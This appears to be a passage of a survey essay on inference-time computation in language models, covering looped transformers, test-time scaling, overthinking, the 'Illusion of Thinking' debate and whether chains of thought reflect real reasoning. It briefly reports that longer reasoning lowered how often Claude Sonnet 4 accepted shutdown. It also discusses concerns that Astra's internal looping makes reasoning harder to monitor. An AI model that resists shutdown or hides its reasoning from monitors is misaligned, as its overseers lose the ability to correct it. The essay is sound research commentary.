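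*Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that enlarging these specialised networks can lower their performance or make it collapse, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to turn them into general-purpose models.

### OpenAI's Astra

A leading commercial model now uses looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported in September that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of Astra's architecture. Safety researchers worry that a model's reasoning will be harder to monitor if more of it happens in internal states instead of text.

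OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to the architecture. He said OpenAI would share more details later.

Pachocki gave the most specific technical detail, saying that the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of a technical essay with an introduction. This is an upper bound on total depth, and we can't tell from it how many layers Astra repeats or how often.

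Raschka (2026) argues in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that looping is probably not why Astra writes shorter chains of thought. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less text. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, according to its system card, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause.

Kahn describes looping as a way to save computing power, whereas Tech Brew's *Astra's black box problem* describes the benefit as more computation per token. Research on looped models fits Tech Brew's description better. Looping could still reduce the total computation for an answer if it let the model write fewer tokens, but OpenAI has not published the measurements needed to test this for Astra.

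### When a loop settles on a wrong answer

Looped models show more convincingly than energy-based transformers that ordinary next-token training can teach a general language model to use extra computation, which answers one of Gladstone and colleagues' questions. The extra computation produces more correct answers as well as lower perplexity. Training requires no reward or judge, although the training text for both large models included questions with answers.

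However, the loops do not check whether those answers are correct. Geiping and colleagues' model stops when its prediction has almost stopped changing, and Ouro's gate learns to stop when another loop would barely improve the prediction. The state can settle on a mistake that the model learned from its training text.

A developer choosing among a looped model's answers therefore has the same options as with any other language model, such as voting, likelihood or a verifier. The larger Ouro-Thinking model solved 64.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 90.0% in at least one of ten attempts. On AIME 2025, the figures were 50.3% and 76.7%. Every attempt used four loops per token, but identifying the correct ones still required an answer key.

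## When longer thinking improves answers and when it does not

Most reasoning models compute for longer by writing a longer chain of thought, and many let the user choose roughly how long. Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models each have five or six effort settings. Agents, which can also run programs and look things up, may work for hours. The extra time often helps, but on some tasks it has no effect or makes the answer worse.

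### Problems within reach

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) sorted mathematics problems by how often the model could solve them. On problems a small model already solved reasonably often, extra computation could help it outperform a model about 14 times as large, but it helped very little on the hardest problems.

That boundary has since moved a long way. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests agents with different token budgets and measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person. In cybersecurity and software, a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best agents could complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability.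 With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours with the same reliability.

These figures come from only two fields, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. Still, they suggest that many failures on long tasks come from running out of budget, which looks the same in a benchmark score as a lack of ability.

### The kind of task

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On the MMLU exams, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

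Longer thinking also helps newer models on tasks that involve no mathematics. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests models on words such as "here" and "this", whose meaning depends on the situation. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest effort, where 1 is a perfect score. Some of this gap is due to GPT-5.2's unusually low score without reasoning, since even the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 0.307 at its weakest setting. A model trained to reason at length may be poor at answering without reasoning.

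Forecasting world events also benefits. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5's accuracy rose with effort up to the "high" setting and then stopped rising. At that setting the model also used many more tools, so it was probably gathering more information as well as thinking longer.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran the broadest comparison. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from extending the largest budget that evaluators typically use:

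| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

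The gains in software were small mostly because the typical budgets were already generous. HealthBench is a real exception, because a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference to any of the six models. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

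These curves cannot show harm from longer thinking, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if a later one was wrong. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then moved away from them. Success rates held on SWE-Bench Pro because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

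### How an extra step can do harm

Dividing a problem into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to slip. Suppose that with k steps, the chance of an error at each one is 0.01 + 0.5/k², and that one uncorrected error ruins the answer. The second term is the difficulty of the step, which shrinks as the steps get smaller. The first is a constant rate of careless slips. The table compares this model with one that finds the problem easier (0.1 in place of 0.5) and one that makes fewer slips (0.001 in place of 0.01):

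| Steps | Original model | Finds the problem easier | Makes fewer slips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% | 89% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 94% | 84% |
| 7 | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| 20 | 80% | 81% | 96% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% | 94% |

Each model has a best reasoning length, beyond which accuracy falls. That length drops from about 7 steps to 3 if the problem is easier for the model, and rises to about 22 if the model makes fewer mistakes. So a better model may need less thinking on a given problem but still benefit from much more thinking on harder ones.

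Several theories predict a best length for reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a result called simplicity bias, in which the best length shrinks as models become more capable. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a tree of choices and derives a single best depth when each choice has enough options. With fewer options, extra reasoning only hurts. The paper's tests on language models are consistent with this theory but do not prove that a best length exists for such models.

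### Overthinking

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists five studies in which accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Much of the evidence for overthinking is weaker than this suggests, because it compares long answers with short ones without experimentally varying their length. *Know When to Stop* (2026), for example, analyses 960 answers by a small Nemotron model to AIME 2024 problems and finds that the longer answers were right less often. But hard problems lead to both longer answers and more wrong ones. If a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time in 2,000 tokens and a hard one 30% of the time in 10,000, its long answers will be wrong more often, even if cutting them short would lower accuracy further.

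A better method is to interrupt a single chain of thought at many points and ask for an answer each time. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this with six models on four groups of benchmarks. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. Most later steps did not change accuracy, but among the steps that did, a larger share lowered it late in the chain than early on.

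Some of that loss may be due to chance, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Users also can't stop at the peak unless they can recognise it, and finding it in these measurements required an answer key.

Wrong answers can also be long because a model drops lines of thought too early, a failure known as underthinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that models' incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. Cutting such answers short would not help, but following one idea for longer might.

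### Inverse scaling

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to make answers worse. The simplest task is to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model decide how much to reason, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but confusion may itself make a model write more. The controlled version is therefore better evidence that length causes errors.

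On the fruit questions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning in both versions. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% when it was asked to reason more. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This drop did not occur when the researchers controlled the length. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

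o3 had trouble when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. One prompt gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started to apply its mathematics. Adding more distractors actually improved o3's accuracy, apparently by making the puzzle harder to recognise.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were much weaker predictors. This problem largely disappeared when the prompt included a few example students with their grades. The extra thinking had led the model to plausible theories that it could not test without those examples.

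On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the researchers asked for more reasoning. But when the model chose how long to reason, its longest answers were clearly less accurate than its shortest. In the long answers, it often second-guessed correct deductions.

Gema and colleagues found no inverse scaling on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to school problems. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in normal use. The evidence is similarly limited for attitudes to being shut down. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, but o3's rose slightly, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

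Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the distractors were misleading text written to resemble the question. Longer answers were less accurate when distractors were present, but the results were mixed without them. Agents with tools did better than the plain models on prompts without distractors and worse on prompts with them, because the agents relied on the distractors and carried them into later steps.

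These two studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether distractors have the same effect on 2026 models. More effort can still lower accuracy in at least one 2026 model. On the task about ambiguous words, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did worse at its "max" setting than at "high". Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both slightly older, also did worse at "high" than at a lower setting.

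### Whether the model can recognise progress

The errors in the table of steps were harmful because nothing caught them. A model that can run its code or check its proof can discard a bad step, so a longer attempt uses more computation but is no less reliable. AISI reports that extra computation seems to help most where agents can check their work, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics.

McFadyen and colleagues told models, in half of the runs, whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it, so much of the benefit of longer thinking on the exam came from an answer key. The feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where models could run programs. It made no significant difference on HealthBench either, so the lack of a simple right-or-wrong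 signal cannot fully explain why scores there stay flat.

Formal verification is close to the ideal case for longer thinking. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and performance showed no sign of levelling off across several orders of magnitude of computation. The benefit of continuing an attempt depended heavily on how the work was organised. A system that split each proof into smaller goals kept improving for up to 1,200 model calls before a second attempt became the better use of computation. A simpler agent that worked through the proof in sequence reached that point at 22 calls.

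Agents can also share what they find. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents exchange results through a common folder. One task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with a required accuracy. Four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best earlier solution. Both size and accuracy are easy to measure, so each agent could see which discoveries were worth copying. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress.

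Extra time is also of little use to an agent that lacks necessary information. Akata (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, reports more than 18,000 runs in which a coding agent had to find and operate a published scientific model. What the agent knew about the task mattered more than its time limit or the size of its model. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or was capable enough to manage without it. An instruction to verify its answer barely changed how the agent checked its work, but a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially.

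People still seem to benefit more than AI agents from extra time. A note on measuring ability from the evaluation group METR (2026) depicts agents' returns to extra spending as flattening sooner than people's, which its author thinks is accurate for most tasks today.

### Gains beyond the computation used in training

A model also has to learn how to use the extra length. Forcing a base model to write "Wait" made it much less accurate, and the looped model Ouro got worse when it ran for more loops than it had in training. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that training on diverse, difficult problems has helped models benefit from longer reasoning in mathematics, medicine and code.

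Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two ways that models improve with more inference-time computation. Some improve only up to the most computation they used per task in training. Others keep improving past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. For example, a model trained with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens is extrapolating if it still improves at a million tokens.

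A single unusually long training task could distort this definition, so Tillman sets the limit, N, at a percentile. Tasks that each use at most N account for 99% of all the computation spent in training. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it uses 20 times N, its ceiling is 20.
- The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts. Suppose a model scores 50 at N and had been gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation. The trend predicts 70 at 100 times N. If the model actually scores 60, the slope is 0.5.

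Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Some early evidence fits this view. *s1* (2025), which describes a method that appends "Wait" to keep a model thinking, reports that all the methods it tried either flattened out or ran into limits on control or context length.

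Recent agents can keep improving with very large token budgets. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. According to AISI, the latest models scored even higher on cybersecurity tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens, and one recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software.

Training on many tasks of that length would be very expensive, so some extrapolation seems likely. But developers do not publish N, the computation used for each training task, and outsiders cannot calculate a ceiling or a slope without it. Long runs may also be more familiar to the model than their total length suggests. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, each call to the model allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and the system replaced older parts of the record with a summary once the record grew too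 long. A run of 10 million tokens is therefore a chain of many shorter episodes, each of which may resemble the model's training.

Tillman expects performance to reach a higher limit where a model can easily recognise small improvements. If so, extrapolation would widen the gap between fields that have good ways to check answers and fields that don't.

### Checkable and open-ended work in 2026

The most spectacular result so far is on a problem where answers can be checked perfectly. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time if all of them worked throughout. A computer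 checked the proof, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own judgement of it.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, which are closer to ordinary work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

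Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The best agent's failure on most freelance projects supports this view. But the best success rate on those projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is also very fast, and there is no common scale for comparing that rise with progress in mathematics. The comparison is also difficult because the mathematics record is a single success with an enormous budget, while the freelance record is an average over many projects, including failures.

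Training, as well as longer thinking with a good checker, may help explain the mathematical result. The systems may have had far more training with verifiable rewards in mathematics than in design or consulting, and that alone could produce a gap even if extra time helped both kinds of work equally. Human ideas may have contributed too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. Both possibilities affect how much of the discovery we can credit to 88 hours of computation, but not whether the proof is correct.

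Rising costs are equally ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that agents may cost more to run because they now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Completing larger tasks is different from spending more computation on the same task to get a better result.

Measuring one model on the same tasks at many thinking budgets would separate some of these explanations. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against budget. For open-ended work, the curves would need to score the answer the agent finally chose rather than its best attempt, since a client receives only one design. Developers would also have to disclose how long their models worked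 on tasks in training before anyone could tell whether a model had practised working that long or was extrapolating.

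## Whether any of this is System 2 reasoning

Papers on inference-time computation often call the result System 2 reasoning. AI researchers disagree about whether neural networks deliberate at all, and psychologists disagree about whether "System 2" is a useful description even of human thought.

### The dispute among psychologists

Theorists have described System 2 as slow, serial, conscious, controlled, abstract and rule-based, among other things. Evans and Stanovich treat only two features as defining, the use of working memory and the ability to reason about hypothetical situations. In their theory, intuition supplies a default answer, which reflection may or may not change.

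The bat-and-ball problem is a standard example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, and finding it usually takes a second look.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that psychologists should stop dividing mental processes into two types. They say nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control vary together, as the division requires. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts how they apply this to the bat-and-ball problem. They call the answer "10 cents" uncontrollable, a Type 1 feature, because no experiment has made people think of a different answer first. They also call it intentional, a Type 2 feature, because it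 comes to mind only when someone is trying to solve the problem.

Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied that the theory does not need the features to occur together, and that one defining feature is enough. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature unrelated to any other cannot support a prediction. They also quoted papers in which members of the same group still described Type 1 processes as fast and Type 2 processes as slow. An earlier commentary, *Only One?* (2013), argues that a default answer followed by possible intervention looks much like a single process.

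AI papers often infer System 2 thinking from extra computation, which corresponds most closely to slowness. If the features of System 2 do not reliably occur together, a model's slowness is no evidence that it has any of the others.

Evans and Stanovich also warn against confusing types of thinking with modes, which are styles of reflective thinking that vary along a continuum. A reasoning model's effort settings look more like modes, because a higher setting gives more of the same kind of processing.

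### What AI researchers have meant

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, helped popularise the term "System 2" in AI with a 2019 talk at NeurIPS. He wanted networks that use attention to select a few high-level concepts at a time and recombine them to handle unfamiliar situations. By this standard, the test is generalisation, so a system that understands a puzzle should be able to solve a larger version of it.

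Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* distinguishes two modes of action. In Mode-1, a system reacts directly to what it perceives. In Mode-2, it uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost, or energy. Mode-2 is close to the hypothetical thinking that Evans and Stanovich describe, because the system works through situations that have not happened. LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models.

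Gladstone and colleagues also minimise an energy, but over predictions rather than actions. They credit energy-based transformers with all three features they want (variable computation, uncertainty and verification), diffusion models with only variable computation, and standard transformers with none. They count computation per prediction, which is fixed in a standard transformer, so a reasoning model built on one doesn't have variable computation in their sense, even if it writes more on harder problems.

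This admittedly incomplete list includes neither of the psychologists' defining features. An energy-based transformer could have all three listed features without considering any hypothetical situations. A chain of thought looks closer to the psychological definition. It keeps intermediate results available for later steps and often contains phrases such as "suppose x is even", though the text may not do what it appears to do.

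### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, an influential test of whether reasoning models generalise. It used four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In one, Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simulator checked every move.

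"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not write long chains of thought. On easy puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on the hardest ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

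Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), calling their chances of reaching artificial general intelligence "truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It found a serious mistake in the River Crossing test. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it.

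Lawsen also argued that output limits explained the failures on Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But most models failed before reaching nine disks. Lawsen suggested that they stopped early to avoid a long answer, and cited outputs containing this explanation. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials.

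Apple's researchers then removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the versions of Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, and their main findings held. Models mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached any output limit. The successful programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the standard solution to Tower of Hanoi is probably in every model's training data.

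*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still had trouble with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often going back and forth without making an illegal move.

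River Crossing gave the opposite result. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with far fewer possible solutions. Puzzle size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the impossible cases had made the models look much worse than they were.

The basic pattern has not disappeared in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, and reports that performance on Tower of Hanoi still collapses sharply as the number of moves grows.

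### Knowing a method and carrying it out

A person can know how to do long division and still get a 50-digit example wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that Apple's researchers mistook this kind of failure for an inability to reason. To separate the two, it tests models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

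LeCun has used similar arithmetic as an argument against language models. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is then

ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This is about 69 steps if p is 99%, 693 if p is 99.9% and 6,931 if p is 99.99%. The formula shows why long tasks are hard, but also that a small improvement per step can make much longer tasks possible.

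Real models do not follow the formula exactly. Those that answered without thinking made more mistakes when their context included their own earlier ones, and this happened in larger models too. Recent thinking models did not have this problem. When models had to complete many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

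*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds the same weakness in Tower of Hanoi. It gives models an explicit rule for every move and labels the disks in random order, so they cannot recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapses as the number of moves grows. The paper attributes this to accumulated errors rather than a failure to find the method.

If the problem is errors in execution, correcting them should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. For each move, they kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, it wins with probability

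pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 99% and k = 4, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, so a million steps have about a 99% chance of being error-free. Without voting, a model with the same accuracy would be expected to fail within about 100 steps. The system solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Small models without long reasoning were sufficient. However, people had divided the task into steps in advance, so the result shows reliable execution but is weak evidence about planning.

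Apple's experiments are therefore better evidence of unreliable execution than of an inability to find a method. They are still relevant to System 2, since keeping track of the disks requires working memory. But many people fail at it too, so failure at eight disks cannot show that a system lacks deliberate thought.

### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop treating a model's intermediate tokens as thoughts. Training with verifiable rewards usually scores only the final answer, so nothing requires the text before it to be valid. They accept that this text improves accuracy, but argue that it can do so without containing sound reasoning that a person could follow.

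Their main evidence comes from transformers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path it found. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check whether the models' own records were valid. They found that whether a record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

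They then trained models on swapped records, so that each maze came with the search steps for a different maze. These models did at least as well as those trained on correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that consistency mattered more than meaning. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the models trained on swapped records, but the records they generated remained almost entirely invalid.

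Similar results appear outside mazes. In question answering, models trained on incorrect reasoning followed by correct answers outperformed models trained on correct reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe another group's work, in which models improved at mathematics after training on solutions with largely incorrect calculations.

A longer record also does not always mean a harder problem. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records when there were no walls, and sometimes ran out of space.

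These experiments show that text can help a model without being valid. They do not show that the content is irrelevant in ordinary reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and its successors, which were not trained on swapped records. Such training encourages a model to ignore the records' content.

Turning reasoning off is a simple way to test whether it matters. When Althoubi did this with a Qwen3 model, accuracy on AIME fell from 76.2% to 22.5%. The effect is much smaller on tasks that models can nearly solve without it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* found that thinking added 3.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions. Claude's gain came entirely from logical reasoning, where it improved by 3.9 points, while its reading comprehension barely changed.

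These comparisons show that writing the text helps, which Kambhampati and colleagues do not dispute, but they do not show whether it helps because of its meaning. The earlier experiment with borrowed tokens suggests that both meaning and form can matter. Starting with "Alright" made a base model more accurate, although the word contains no mathematics, and the trained model's choice of particular words later in the text raised accuracy further.

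The best evidence that a model uses the reasoning it writes comes from tasks with too many steps for a single pass through the network. When a model can add 100 numbers by writing a chain of thought but cannot add even four without writing anything, the most plausible explanation is that it uses the written totals to calculate the sum. Theoretical results on fixed-depth transformers support this, although they would hold even if people could not read the written steps.

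When a model already has an answer, the reasoning text may have little effect on it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much different sources influenced three Claude models and a Qwen model. Sources with bogus numbers were about as persuasive as sources with plausible methods, whether thinking was on or off. The paper concludes that this weakness is present before the reasoning starts and that reasoning does not correct it.

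Habits that look useful can also have little effect on accuracy. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on reasoning-heavy benchmarks, thinking models recovered from failures 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as models that had only learned to follow instructions. On one of these benchmarks, the recovery rates were 16.8% and 6.3%, yet accuracy was nearly the same, at 51.4% and 51.5%. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the thinking models recovered less often.

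Together, these studies suggest that written reasoning influences the answer most when the task needs intermediate results, and least when the model already leans towards an answer. This is an inference from very different experiments, and no single study here tests it on both kinds of task.

Convincing text is a practical danger to users because it makes wrong answers more believable. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who could not check the model's answers themselves trusted them more when shown its reasoning or a summary of it, whether or not the answers were right.

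### Which sceptical claims have failed

Several sceptical predictions about what models would be able to do have held up poorly. Shojaee and colleagues asked how anyone could expect a model that fails at sequential steps to write complex code or coordinate tools. Agents now complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. The argument that errors must accumulate until long tasks become impossible has also failed, since agents can check their work and start again. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a system that fails at Tower of Hanoi may still contribute to a proof of a famous open problem.

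The claim that such models will never reach general intelligence is harder to settle, because researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence. But the Tower of Hanoi results were weak evidence for it. Apple's researchers deliberately excluded tools, which is reasonable when testing unaided reasoning but makes the results a poor basis for predicting what an agent with a computer can do.

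These achievements have little bearing on Kambhampati and colleagues' claims about mechanism. A correct proof does not show that the text the model wrote while looking for it was valid, that the text describes the computation that found it, or that the model thinks as people do. Better benchmark scores will not answer these questions, so researchers would have to change parts of the reasoning, or the network's internal states, and see whether the model's answers change as the written argument implies.

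Kambhampati and colleagues also recommend trusting an answer based on outside checks rather than on the reasoning text. The recent mathematical results support this advice, because mathematicians can accept them on the basis of computer-checked proofs without reading what the agents wrote along the way.

### What the label changes

Many current models do System 2 reasoning if the term is defined by behaviour. They use more computation on harder problems, often get better answers as a result, and sometimes find and correct their own mistakes. Under this definition, "System 2" is a convenient name for abilities that researchers can measure directly.

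If the System 2 label requires the same kind of process that people use, whether it applies to models is an open question. Like human working memory, a context window holds intermediate results, but its capacity is far larger, at up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A model can write about a hypothetical situation, but it is unclear how far it keeps that situation separate from what it treats as true. Psychologists also disagree about how human thinking works, so there is no agreed description to compare the model with.

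Neither standard determines whether a model needs a verifier. Mathematicians deliberate by any definition, and they still referee each other's proofs. Meyerson and colleagues, however, needed no verifier to choose a million correct moves with small models that did no long reasoning, because the right move was reliably the most common answer. A developer who wants to do without a verifier has to find out how often the model's most common answer is wrong on the task.
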